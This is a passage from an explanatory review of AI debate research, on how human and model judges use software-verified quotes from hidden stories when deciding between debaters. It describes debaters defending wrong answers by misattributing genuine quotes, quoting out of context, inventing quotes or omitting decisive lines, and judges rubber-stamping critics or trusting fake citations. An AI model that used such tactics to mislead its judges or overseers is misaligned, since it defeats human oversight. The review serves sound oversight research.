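# How Human and Language-Model Judges Weigh Quoted Evidence in AI Debates

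## What does the judge of an AI debate see, and how are quotes marked?

AI debate is a method for checking the answers of an AI system that knows more than the person or model checking it. Two debaters argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge reads the exchange and picks one. The debaters are usually language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, but in some experiments they are people. The judge can also be a person or a model. In the experiments most informative about evidence, the question is about a text that the debaters can read but the judge cannot. The judge sees only the debaters' arguments and the short passages they quote. Software checks those passages against the text and marks the ones that match, so the marked quotes are the only part of the debate that a debater cannot invent.

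Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* to address a problem in training. Developers shape a model's behaviour partly by having people judge its output, which works as long as a person can do the task or at least recognise a good result. It fails when an answer contains a flaw too subtle for the person to find. They proposed having a second, equally capable system look for the flaw and rewarding it for convincing the judge. In their example, one debater recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other Bali. Bali sounds better until the first debater points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the second can then reply that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The judge has to follow only the line of dispute that the debaters thought decisive, without knowing everything about either destination. The method depends on the claim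 that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and the three researchers acknowledged that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. OpenAI's short announcement of the work, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), stated the larger aim of training systems for tasks beyond human ability while keeping them in line with human preferences.

The role of quotes goes back to the same proposal. Irving and colleagues let debaters reveal small pieces of material that is too large to show a judge, such as a huge image or the whole internet. Debate works only if the revealed piece cannot itself be a lie, since arguing about a coin toss is no use if the coin stays hidden. Their first experiment met this condition with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple image classifier that saw only a few pixels, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters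 competed to choose six of the pixels it saw. In a debate about a text, a quote that software has matched to the source plays the same role as a pixel. But a quote is much richer than a pixel, and a debater can say a good deal about what it means.

### The hidden-passage task

The texts come from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading test with 6,737 multiple-choice questions on 381 English texts. Most of the texts are fiction from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. The fiction is largely science fiction, mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s. The texts average about 5,000 tokens, the word-sized units in which models process language. Hired writers, many with a background in literature or teaching, read each text in full and wrote questions with four possible answers. One group of readers then had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more seconds to answer.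 A second group could read for as long as they liked, and also judged whether each question had a single clear answer and which wrong option was the best "distractor". About half the questions went into a HARD subset because most of the hurried readers got them wrong. New readers with unlimited time reached 89.1% on that subset by majority vote.

Debate researchers take questions about the science-fiction stories from the HARD subset and cut the four options to two, the correct answer and the best distractor. For example, one question is what a character called Paul is doing in Tangier. The correct answer is that he is on a business trip to find a source of protein, and the distractor is that he is scouting locations for thrill-seeking tourists. Both sound equally odd to someone who has not read the story. Researchers use obscure fiction so that the judge has no prior knowledge to rely on.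 When judges in one study estimated each answer's chance of being correct before the debate began, their estimate was between 45% and 55% in 91% of cases.

Hiding the passage also forces the judge to use the debate. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, first tried questions that the judge could attempt unaided. With GPT-4 as both debater and judge, debate was less accurate than asking the model directly on nine of ten benchmarks. A judge who can work out the answer alone may ignore the transcript, and a debater with no text to quote often cannot build a case for a wrong answer. A passage that only the debaters can read removes both difficulties. It gives them more information than the judge, but they need not reason any better, so results from this task are weak evidence about how a judge would handle a debater who does.

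### Two studies and a baseline

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports the earlier of the two main studies, run at New York University between February and August 2023. The 19 participants served as both debaters and judges, and 12 of them were undergraduates from the university's debate team. The judge was always a person, but the debaters were either people or GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The study produced 413 sessions: 154 debates between people, 87 debates between copies of GPT-4, and 172 sessions with a single expert, described below.

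A debate began with the judge's starting estimate and two opening statements, which the debaters wrote without seeing each other's. The judge and the debaters then took turns until the judge chose to stop. A turn could contain up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, so the two debaters together could quote at most about 1.8% of a typical story in one round. The judge's screen highlighted verbatim quotes in yellow, and a side panel listed them in story order. Numbers gave each quote's position, which let a judge see where the gaps were. One judge asked a debater for the whole passage between two of these numbers, but it exceeded the limit, and the debater supplied only pieces of it.

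A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the final probability they gave the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each time they prolonged the debate. Before that deduction, a judge who ended at 90% on the correct answer lost about 0.15 points, one who ended at 50% lost one point, and one who put 99% on the wrong answer lost more than six. Judges score best on average under this rule by reporting their honest probability. The researchers paid judges by the hour regardless of score, so the incentive to score well was a place on a leaderboard.

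Khan and colleagues used only language models as debaters, drawn from the GPT, Claude and Mixtral families of 2023, all long since superseded. Debates lasted three rounds, and in each round both debaters wrote at the same time. The instructions asked for about 100 words per argument, including quotes, and the researchers generated spare arguments so they could discard any outside a range of 70 to 150 words. Four models judged debates on several hundred questions, reading each finished debate twice with the answers in swapped positions. For the human trial, the team recruited 30 people and kept 21, selecting them by how much they agreed with one another and how well they explained their decisions, without using the correct answers. The main test, on 47 questions, yielded 953 human judgements. In some sessions the judge could comment after each round, while in others the judge only read the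 finished transcript.

The New York judges could ask for more passages, saw where each passage appeared in the story, and learned after every debate whether they had been right. The later judges got no such feedback after their training, and those who read finished transcripts saw only the passages the debaters had selected.

Both studies compare debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, which is correct half the time, and the judge asks questions. Michael and colleagues devised consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common training method that rewards a model for answers people rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, a model trained this way may learn only to sound truthful. Both teams gave the consultant twice as much space as each debater to keep the total amount of text equal. The consultant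 has no opponent, so if the consultant leaves out the one line that would settle the question, nobody else can present it. The judge cannot easily tell whether contrary evidence is missing from the story or only from the conversation.

### The quote check

Khan and colleagues describe their quote check in the most detail. It resembles an earlier check that Anthropic (2023) described in a progress update on its debate research. Anthropic also told the judge to trust only verified quotes. It did not limit how much of the passage a debater could quote, and found that the amount quoted stayed roughly constant during training.

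The debater, which has access to the full story, copies out a passage and puts quote tags around it. Software then strips the punctuation from both the passage and the story, converts them to lower case, and searches the story for the passage as a single unbroken string. It replaces the debater's tags with tags that label the passage as verified if it finds the string and unverified if it doesn't. The software does not check words that are in ordinary quotation marks without tags. Both debaters see the labels in the transcript in later rounds, so an opponent can point to a failed quote.

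A model judge reads the labels as part of the text, along with an instruction not to trust unverified quotes and to treat untagged ones as unverified. A human judge sees colours: green for verified, yellow for unverified. (In the New York study yellow had meant the opposite.)

The story about Paul contains the sentence "Humanoid flesh is considered quite a delicacy." A debater arguing that he came for protein might use it in any of these ways:

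| What the debater writes | What the software does | What a human judge sees |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged: humanoid flesh is considered quite a delicacy | Finds a match; the missing capital and full stop make no difference | A verified quote, in green |
| Tagged: human flesh is regarded as a great delicacy | Finds no match, although the sense is nearly the same | An unverified quote, in yellow |
| In ordinary quotation marks, untagged: "Humanoid flesh is considered quite a delicacy." | Nothing | Plain text with no colour |

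The quote in the last row is accurate but gets no mark. An honest debater can therefore lose credit by miscopying a quote or forgetting a tag, and a judge who assumes every unmarked quote is fabricated will sometimes be wrong.

It is a more serious error when a misleading quote is marked as verified. The mark means only that the words appear in that order somewhere in the source. It doesn't show who says them, when, whether the speaker is sincere, or what the next sentence adds. Because the software accepts any unbroken stretch of text, a debater could take the sentence "I do not believe that Paul is lying", tag only the last three words, and have "Paul is lying" marked as verified.

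The sample transcripts that Khan and colleagues published contain subtler cases. In the story behind the Tangier debate, two aliens talk about their work. Paul says he is researching for a meat trust, and the narrator answers that he is scouting for thrill tourists. The debater with the wrong answer quoted the narrator's speech word for word and attributed it to Paul. Both speeches are in the story, but neither quotation included the surrounding lines that show who is talking. In another debate, the question was what a girl called Teena does in the opening chapters, and the wrong answer was that her friend Eddie teaches her about isotopes on a hike. The debater defending it quoted Eddie's real explanation of uranium atoms, which he gives later, over dinner.

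Omissions are even harder to spot. One consultant had to argue that a mysterious stranger, Haron Gorka, was using a false name, when he was actually a visitor from another star. The consultant accurately quoted townspeople who had never heard of him, but left out a line in which a character speaks of having travelled between star systems for centuries. No check on individual quotes can detect such an omission, because each quote is accurate. Relevance, context and completeness are left to the opposing debater to dispute and to the judge to weigh.

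The mark is still useful. Khan and colleagues point out that without it, a debater on the wrong side could make up a story in which its answer is correct, and a judge without the text couldn't tell. With the check, a debater can still mislead the judge by how it selects and interprets evidence, but not by inventing it.

### How the studies measure judges and debaters

Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer. Guessing gives 50%. For debates, Khan and colleagues measure it with two copies of the same model as opponents, so that neither debater is more skilled. For consultancy, they average the judge's accuracy with truthful and untruthful consultants, because a judge who believed everybody would otherwise score well whenever the consultant was truthful. Human judges of debates scored 84% in the New York study, where the debaters were people, and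 88% in the later one. The best model judge scored 76%.

Accuracy requires an answer key. Persuasiveness does not, and for this the researchers use the Elo rating, a score borrowed from chess and computed from wins and losses. Here a win means that the judge chose the debater's answer. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win a share of debates equal to

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

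Debaters with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning, and a debater rated 100 points above its opponent has about a 64% chance. Every pair of debaters argues each question from both sides, so neither benefits from being assigned the easier answer. A high rating shows that a debater persuades the judge, but not that it persuades the judge of true things. To examine this, Khan and colleagues calculate one rating for debaters assigned the correct answer and another for those assigned the wrong one.

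The team used best-of-N to make debaters more persuasive without retraining them. The model writes N versions of its next argument, and the quote check runs on each. Another model, which has not seen the story, stands in for the judge. It reads each version alongside a stock reply from the opponent and gives a probability that the debater's answer is correct. The version with the highest probability goes into the debate. The human trial used N = 16. This procedure selects for whatever raises the stand-in's probability, whether or not it is good evidence. If long arguments or verified marks raise that probability too much, best-of-16 will tend to select arguments that exploit this bias.

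The remaining measure is calibration, or how closely a judge's stated confidence matches how often the judge is right. When a well-calibrated judge gives answers at 80% confidence, about four in five are correct. Michael and colleagues group judgements into bands ten percentage points wide and average the gap between confidence and accuracy, which gives the expected calibration error. Khan and colleagues report the Brier score for their human judges, which uses the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better on both. Calibration matters for quotes because a judge misled by a genuine but irrelevant passage does less harm at 55% confidence than at 95%.

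A judge who sees only the transcript might be swayed by things other than the strength of the evidence. The judge may believe a claim because the quote next to it is marked as verified, which is a form of authority bias. The judge may also prefer the longer argument or the one with more quotes, whatever its quality (verbosity bias), or lean towards the answer listed first or the debater who speaks last (position bias). Finally, the judge may accept a debater's account of what a quote proves instead of interpreting the quoted words independently.

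## Do judges decide on the quotes or on the arguments around them?

A debate transcript mixes quotes from the story with the debaters' own arguments, and we can't tell from a verdict which of them the judge relied on. The most direct test is to remove one and measure accuracy again. Khan and colleagues did this with a language model as judge, and the model was most accurate when it saw only the quotes. The evidence about people is less direct and comes from a survey, from the small share of the story that judges saw, and from older experiments in which people read selected passages with or without arguments.

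### Removing the quotes or the arguments

Khan and colleagues ran the hidden-passage task in three versions, in which debaters could supply only quotes, only arguments, or both. GPT-4-Turbo, OpenAI's leading model in late 2023, was both debater and judge, with best-of-16 selection for the debaters' submissions. The judge was most accurate with quotes alone and least accurate with arguments alone, and the order was the same in consultancy. The researchers give no figure for quotes alone in their text, but they call the accuracy "much higher" than the accuracy with both, which was about 76% in the main experiment.

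As expected, accuracy falls when the quotes are removed, since nothing then stops a debater from inventing the story. But adding arguments to the quotes also made the judge less accurate, although an argument is supposed to explain the evidence. Khan and colleagues infer that free text helps the debater with the wrong answer more than the debater with the right one.

An example in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) suggests how this can happen. The question is about the main concern of an alien ship with people on board. The right answer is that the ship wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer replaces the masters with bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the same speech, in which the ship says its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The writer defending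 the wrong answer added that a demand for unharmed captives is typical of bounty hunters. Without that sentence, the two sides rest on much the same evidence, and nothing in the shared speech points to bounty hunters.

But the writer with the right answer also needed prose to point out that the story never mentions bounty hunters, because no quotation can show that something is missing from a text. A judge who cannot read the story has reason to believe this claim only because an opponent who has read it would quote any mention of bounty hunters. Arguments can therefore carry information that quotes cannot, and the ablation measures only the balance of their good and bad effects.

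Best-of-16 selection may have affected that balance. In ordinary debates, ratings varied much more among the 16 drafts for the wrong answer than among the 16 for the right answer, so selection had more bad wrong-answer drafts to discard. GPT-4-Turbo both rated the drafts and judged the debates, so the selected drafts were ones that this particular judge found convincing.

The result comes from one judge model, now three years old, on one task. Debaters who could not write prose may have filled the space with more quotes, which would have shown the judge more of the story and could alone have raised its accuracy. The type of question probably matters too. Khan and colleagues examined the debates that human judges got wrong and found that the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotes in 26% of them and required large inferences or guesses beyond the text in 14%. Quotes alone would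 presumably serve a judge badly on such questions. The researchers kept both quotes and arguments in their main experiments because people find that format more natural to read and because it is closer to how people use language models.

### What human judges reported

Khan and colleagues did not repeat the ablation with human judges, but they did ask them how they decided. Of the 21 judges, 16 filled in a feedback form, and 13 of those (81%) said they mostly relied on quotes. None said they usually made up their minds after the first round.

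The judges' answers are weak evidence of what influenced their decisions. People are often wrong about why they decided something, and relying on quotes was also the respectable answer to give. The green marks on verified quotes may have encouraged that answer, and selecting judges for their explanations may have favoured people who justify a decision by citing a quote. Even a judge who sincerely relies on a quote may still be relying on the debater's account of it. The form went out in late 2023, after the fourth of the team's trial experiments, so the answers reflect judging habits before the main test began. Five judges did not reply, so the share for the whole panel could be anywhere from 62% to 86%.

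The mistakes that judges made in the main test are more informative because they show what judges did. For every wrong verdict, the researchers read the transcript, the judge's explanation and the relevant parts of the story. In 67% of the wrong verdicts in debates, the debater with the correct answer had chosen poor quotes. Often the debater left out a line that plainly proved the answer or disproved an opponent's claim, or repeated an old quote instead of finding a new one. This is what we would expect if judges decide largely on the quotes. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also counted poor quoting in the debates that judges got right, because if it was just as common there, it would explain little about the mistakes.

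### How little of the story judges saw

In the debates between people that Michael and colleagues ran, the debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, which is about 970 characters (roughly 170 words) for a typical story. In consultancies between people, it was 5.8%, or about 1,600 characters. Judges could have asked for more rounds and pieced together more of the plot, for a small penalty to their score, but they generally stopped long before that. Michael and colleagues conclude that judges relied on their interaction with the experts instead of working out the story from the evidence.

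The first part of that conclusion is sound, because nobody can reconstruct a long story from 170 words. But the arguments may not have decided the verdict. A debater who knows the question and the story can include the decisive line in those 170 words, and a judge who relies on that line is deciding on a quote. The 3.5% figure is therefore consistent with judges deciding on the quotes or on the arguments.

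Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies, although they saw less of the story in the debates. Michael and colleagues hypothesize that a judge has little reason to take a lone consultant's word, so the consultant has to fall back on evidence, whereas a claim in a debate gains credibility when the opponent fails to refute it. On this view, arguments help human judges, but only because an opponent is there to answer them. The paper's error analysis also supports a simpler explanation, that debate brings out key quotes the judge would otherwise miss. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. An opponent would have had a strong reason to quote it.

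### Selected sentences with no argument

Several years before these studies, *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2019) tested something close to a debate made only of quotes. The researchers assigned each possible answer to a program that could only quote sentences from a passage. Each program looked for the sentences that would make a question-answering model most confident in the program's answer. The researchers then showed the chosen sentences to people who had not read the passage.

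In the first test, each person saw one sentence and chose among four answers. The questions came from RACE, a collection of English reading exams for students in China. The table shows the share of people who chose the answer the sentence was meant to support.

| Sentence shown | When that answer was right | When that answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 15.8% |
| One that a person selected | 75.1% | 30.4% |
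| One that the best program selected | 74.6% | 31.1% |

Showing people one quoted sentence with no commentary raised the share who chose the answer it supported by 22 percentage points when that answer was right and 15 when it was wrong. The share who chose a given wrong answer roughly doubled, even though every quote was genuine. The choice of quote can therefore mislead people, as can the arguments around it.

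In a second test, people saw the sentences selected for all the competing answers together, which is closer to a debate. They read an average of 3.3 sentences from passages of about 18 and answered 73.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 82.3% when they read the full passage and 52.5% when they read none of it. About a fifth of the text therefore gave them about two thirds of the benefit of the whole passage. The competition between answers explains little of this gain, because people did about as well (73.5%) with sentences that a person had picked without favouring any answer. The 73.2% was also the best result among several selection programs, and the worst program led to 65.7%.

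Models could be much easier to sway with a single sentence. In one of the researchers' examples, a question about the topic of a short conversation about the future had three possible answers. For each one, a program found a line that made the judge more than 99% confident in that answer. The judge was a version of BERT, a 2018 language model far weaker than GPT-4-Turbo, and it saw only one side's line at a time. In Khan and colleagues' quotes-only debates, the judge saw both sides' selections, which may be a large part of why it did so well with quotes alone.

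### Judges who could skim the passage

The Perez experiment had no arguments, so it cannot show whether they would have helped. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested whether arguments help in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. Experienced writers read the QuALITY stories and wrote an argument of up to 500 characters for either the right answer or a wrong one, supported by one to three extracts of up to 250 characters each. The judges were 194 crowd workers who, unlike the judges in the later studies, could open the story, but only for 90 seconds. Some saw the story alone, some saw the story and the extracts, and some saw the arguments as well.

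The workers were most accurate with the story and the quoted extracts, and least accurate with the story alone, so the quotes helped them and the arguments added nothing. The quotes may have helped partly because workers could click on one to go to its place in the story, which a judge in the hidden-passage task cannot do.

Many of the workers seem to have paid little attention to the arguments. The median worker took 54 seconds with the extracts alone and 57 seconds with both extracts and arguments, although a pair of arguments could run to 1,000 characters. In a follow-up survey of 91 workers, those who said they read the extracts were significantly more accurate than those who said they did not. Accuracy did not differ significantly between those who said they read the arguments and those who said they ignored them, and a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted the arguments. These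 results rely on self-reports, and conscientious workers may be more likely both to read the extracts and to answer correctly.

In their two-turn study, Parrish and colleagues addressed two objections, that the workers were too rushed and that neither argument answered the other. Writers added a rebuttal to each argument, and 16 judges, selected for their performance in a pilot, had up to five minutes for each judgement. They were right 74.8% of the time with the story and extracts, 72.8% when they also saw the opening arguments, and 72.2% after the rebuttals. The researchers then changed the scoring so that judges did better to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure. Judges who saw arguments were still right slightly less often, but they were also wrong slightly less often, because they abstained more. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. Every judge saw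 extracts, so the study measured the value of arguments but not of quotes.

Judges did well with debate a year later in a study by Michael and colleagues, who give three reasons why their result differs. Their debates had no fixed length, so debaters always had to expect that their opponent would get another chance to expose a lie. Their judges could question the debaters. The judges also had no access to the story, whereas a judge who can skim it may learn more from that than from the arguments.

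Despite these differences, the two sets of results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, and both contain arguments. They did not compare a debate with its quotes alone, which is close to what Parrish and colleagues did. Debate could beat consultancy because it brings out quotes from both sides, even if the arguments around the quotes are useless. As in the two earlier studies, arguments did not improve on quotes in the ablation by Khan and colleagues. The judge in that ablation had no story to skim, so skimming cannot fully explain the results.

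### Debates with nothing hidden

A quote from a hidden story gives the judge information it can't get any other way. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate has less of an advantage when the judge can read the passage, which suggests that some of its benefit comes from finding evidence for the judge rather than helping the judge reason. In a debate about a computer program or a logic puzzle, the judge has the whole problem from the start, so the debaters have no hidden source to quote and most of what they add is argument.

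In February 2026 Elasky and Nakasako reported on debates of this kind in which the judges were small models, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-4B, and the debaters were somewhat stronger models from the same families. In one format two debaters each proposed a solution and then argued about both. The researchers compared the verdicts with those of a judge that saw only the two solutions. Reading the debate changed 21% of verdicts, and 76% of those changes were for the worse, so the speeches made about 16 verdicts in every 100 less accurate and improved at most 5. When the two models each defended their own solution without debating, their speeches changed only 4.6% of verdicts.

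These figures apply to the format with two proposed solutions and should not be carried over to debates about stories. The post does not state which of its two tests they come from, though they follow a discussion of the GPT-5 models on BigCodeBench+, a set of programming tasks. More importantly, both solutions could be wrong, whereas one debater is always right in the hidden-passage task. Most of the damage occurred when both solutions were wrong. In those cases on the programming tasks, the GPT-5 judge gave the correct verdict 11% of the time after a debate, against 62% after two separate consultancies. Elasky and Nakasako think that a judge who sees two confident debaters answering each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right.

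The same researchers, with Goyal, got better results from a different format in May. One model proposed a solution, and a second model, the critic, could agree or disagree. Debate beat consultancy for three of the five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Much of the improvement came from judges endorsing fewer wrong solutions. Almost all of it came from the critic's first message, and further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable effect.

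A good critic's message contains something the judge can test. In a programming task, this may be an input on which the proposed program fails, which the judge can check by tracing the program. Such a counterexample works much like a verified quote, because the judge does not have to trust the speaker. To find out whether judges do such testing, Elasky and colleagues reviewed a sample of correct verdicts. In the three successful pairs, the judge worked through the problem itself in 78% to 100% of these verdicts. In one of the unsuccessful pairs, the judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, did so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic. With a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31% and mostly summarised what the two sides had said.

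A judge that writes out its own check may still be following the critic. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a post updated in June, describes much of the judges' behaviour as likely "rubber stamping", even though they were instructed to verify each solution independently. In one of the successful pairs, the judge's recall, meaning the share of cases it classified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Part of that gap arises because critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, where a judge would struggle anyway. The judge and critic were also both Qwen3.5 models and may share blind spots. One commenter objected that a critic who is free to agree makes this a grading aid rather than an adversarial debate, and the researchers accepted that their format is not adversarial. They have not yet shown whether a judge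 would follow a critic as readily if the critic always had to disagree.

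## Do judges trust a quote because it is marked or cited?

A judge who cannot read the story can tell a real quote from an invented one only by its mark. Khan and colleagues took finished debates and changed only the marks. The changes had no effect on their model judge until they rewrote its instructions. No one appears to have run this test with human judges. The nearest evidence on people comes from studies of chatbot answers with and without citations. In the one randomised experiment among these studies, citations raised trust slightly, although readers seldom looked at the cited sources.

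### Changing the marks and keeping the words

Khan and colleagues made altered copies of transcripts from debates on 150 QuALITY questions. In some copies they removed the quote tags. In others they relabelled one debater's verified quotes as unverified, either for the debater with the correct answer or for the one with the wrong answer. The arguments and the quoted words stayed the same, so any change in the judge's accuracy had to come from the labels.

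A judge who ignores the labels and a judge who obeys them should respond differently to the relabelled copies:

| Change to the transcript | Accuracy if the judge ignores labels | Accuracy if the judge obeys labels |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong side's quotes become "unverified" | Stays the same | Rises |
| Right side's quotes become "unverified" | Stays the same | Falls |

With the first version of the judge's instructions, changing the labels had little effect on accuracy. The judge trusted unverified quotes as much as verified ones. Khan and colleagues attribute this to a general tendency of language models to believe what they read unless careful instructions prevent it. With a stricter prompt, accuracy changed as predicted in the last column.

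With 150 questions, an accuracy of around 75% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. Accuracy stayed about the same under the first prompt, which rules out a large effect of the labels but not one of a few points. The result under the stricter prompt is harder to attribute to chance, because accuracy rose in one condition and fell in the other, as expected.

The final prompt states a rule against trusting unverified quotes where it explains the labels, then repeats it after the transcript: "do not trust quotes that are not verified". The judge must also reason in writing before it answers, starting with whether it can trust the arguments "based on verified quotes". Khan and colleagues introduced the fuller explanation and the advice on reasoning together, so we cannot tell from their test which of the two made the difference.

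The model judges sometimes trusted unverified quotes even when instructed not to. Khan and colleagues list this as one of four biases and call it sycophancy, a word that more often describes a model's habit of agreeing with its user.

Less direct evidence also suggests that the labels affected verdicts. Debaters with best-of-N selection used more verified quotes, on average, than the same models without it. The model choosing among drafts could see the labels and had instructions similar to the judge's, so it may have passed over drafts with quotes that failed verification. But drafts with more verified quotes also contain more of the story's actual text, so the model may have favoured the evidence itself. GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest debater, had a notably low share of unverified quotes, which Khan and colleagues think is probably one reason for its success.

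### The cost of ignoring the mark and the cost of obeying it

If a judge ignores the marks, an invented quote works as well as a real one. The debater with the wrong answer can then invent any sentence that supports that answer, and the opponent can only deny that the sentence is in the story. A judge who can't see the story can settle that dispute only by looking at the marks.

A judge who follows the marks will sometimes penalize an honest debater for a miscopied quote. In the relabelling test, when Khan and colleagues removed the mark from every verified quote of the debater with the correct answer, the judge who followed the marks became less accurate. This was an extreme case, and the harm should be smaller in an ordinary debate, where only some quotes fail the check.

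How much an unverified label ought to count against a debater depends on why quotes fail. Suppose both debaters make copying slips equally often, and the debater with the wrong answer also invents some quotes. If the judge starts at 50%, the chance that a debater with a failed quote is on the wrong side follows from the two rates. The rates below are made up for illustration:

| Quotes that fail through a copying slip | Further quotes that the wrong side invents | Chance that a debater with a failed quote is wrong |
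|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 5% | 67% |
| 1% | 20% | 95% |

In the first row, a failed quote doesn't indicate which debater is right, so a judge who discards it only loses evidence. In the last row, a failed quote is almost proof that the debater who used it is on the wrong side. An instruction never to trust an unverified quote therefore suits the last row much better than the first.

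Khan and colleagues' debaters seem to have produced both kinds of failure. To find fabricated quotes, the researchers searched for quotes of more than seven words that had no measurable overlap with the story's wording. Weaker debaters tended to use more fabricated or poorly matching quotes, and GPT-4-Turbo used fewer fabricated ones than Claude or GPT-3.5-Turbo. The judge saw the same "unverified" label whether the debater had changed one word or made up the whole sentence.

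Strictness looks better once debaters can adapt to the judge. A debater that learns from its wins will learn to invent quotes if the judge ignores labels, and to copy exactly if the judge is strict, which should make honest slips rarer. Khan and colleagues encouraged exact copying by warning their debaters that they would be penalized for unverified quotes. Some debaters also had a critic, a second model that read each draft and pointed out quotes that didn't match. These measures reduce how often a strict judge penalizes honest debaters for slips, but they don't help an honest debater who still makes one.

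### What the relabelling test leaves open

The test shows that a model judge can learn to discount quotes without the mark. It cannot show whether the judge gives too much credit to quotes with the mark, because Khan and colleagues changed only the quotes' labels, not their relevance. Accuracy fell when the correct side's quotes lost their mark, but this could happen either because the judge read verified quotes closely and set the others aside, or because it favoured whichever side had more marks without paying much attention to the words.

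To separate them, researchers would need quotes that are genuine but prove nothing. Some judges would see such a quote marked as verified, and others would see it with no mark and no mention of a check. If the mark made judges more likely to accept the debater's answer, they would be treating proof that the words exist as proof of the claim. The final prompt may encourage this mistake. It correctly defines a verified quote as an exact match but doesn't warn that an exact match can be irrelevant. It also invites the judge to use an argument's verified quotes to decide whether to trust the whole argument.

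Later debate studies have kept the marks, but none appears to have varied them, with either human or model judges. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) is the largest, a Google DeepMind study with nine tasks and 128 questions from each. In three of the tasks, only the debaters could read the source text, which was a QuALITY story, a Wikipedia article or an expert's explanation of the answer to a hard science question. The researchers asked debaters for a "passage" instead of a "quote", because "quote" had led models to copy only what characters said and to find nothing in articles without characters.

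Kenton and colleagues also told the judge not to trust unverified quotes, but they dropped the reminder after the transcript, and in their main experiments the judge answered without written reasoning. When they did ask for reasoning, accuracy fell or did not change significantly. Khan and colleagues had added explicit instructions and advice on reasoning to make their judge respect the labels. Kenton and colleagues' judges may have respected the labels anyway, but the published accuracy figures don't show whether they did. On the hidden-text tasks, three of the four judge models did better with a debate than with the question alone. The weakest, Gemma 7B, gained nothing measurable from the marked passages and arguments together.

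Khan and colleagues' experiment cannot show how much judges benefit from seeing the story's text and how much from knowing that the text is real, because removing the quotes also removed the marks. Kenton and colleagues nonetheless interpret the higher accuracy of the quotes-only debates as a sign that quote verification helps the judge more than argument does. They make a stronger point when they caution that a tool for verifying quotes may not be realistic when people have to supervise systems far more capable than themselves.

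Marks on quotes are harder to interpret in debates about real-world claims, because a web page can be quoted exactly and still be wrong, whereas a story is the final authority on what happened in it. The debaters in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) argue about factual claims using reference sources, and are instructed to put evidence inside "v_evidence" tags and add the source's address. The name resembles the "v_quote" tag in Khan and colleagues' system, which only the software can apply. A tag that a debater writes is no more reliable than the debater's word unless something else checks it, so a judge who has learned to trust verified tags in one system could easily trust similar tags too much in another.

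### References shown to language models

Authority bias is a tendency to believe a claim because it carries a citation or another sign of authority, regardless of what the source says. Most research on this bias in language models comes from automatic grading, in which one model scores or compares other models' answers. These experiments have an advantage over the relabelling test because researchers can attach a reference that adds no evidence and see whether the verdict changes.

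Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, built an automated test for twelve biases and applied it to six popular models. To test authority bias, they used 150 pairs of answers. A model invented a plausible book reference for one answer in each pair, and the judge then compared the two answers again. In one example, the false statement that 3.11 is greater than 3.8 is supported by a citation to page 143 of an imaginary book on "The Art Of Decimal-Comparison". They measured the robustness rate, which is the share of verdicts that stay the same after the reference is added. When the reference is added to the worse answer, as in their worked example, a changed verdict means that the fake reference has led the judge to prefer that answer.

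Across all twelve biases, Ye and colleagues found that advanced models did well overall but still showed significant biases in certain tasks. As in a debate, the judge compares two answers and cannot open the cited book, but here neither answer responds to the other. In a debate, the opponent could point out that the book does not exist or that no book is needed to compare two decimals. In a hidden-passage debate where the verification marks work, a made-up reference would be like an unverified quote, which the judge is told to distrust.

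Authority is still among the larger biases in more recent work. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) compares seven biases in model judges on nine datasets. Its summary figure for authority is −0.79, larger in size than the −0.60 for verbosity but about half the −1.56 for bandwagon bias, a tendency to side with a reported majority. The authority figure varied by subject, from −0.32 on a set of social reasoning problems to −1.25 on medical research questions. These figures can be used to compare biases, but not to work out what share of verdicts a fake reference would overturn.

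An experiment with longer texts suggests the opposite. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected real web pages that disagree about contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model one paragraph supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", and told it to answer only from the text. A paragraph's win rate was the share of these pairings in which the model gave that paragraph's answer. They paired each paragraph with at least five opposing ones, in both orders. For Llama 2, one of the five models tested, the collection contained 238 questions and 2,208 paragraphs, which averaged 365 words.

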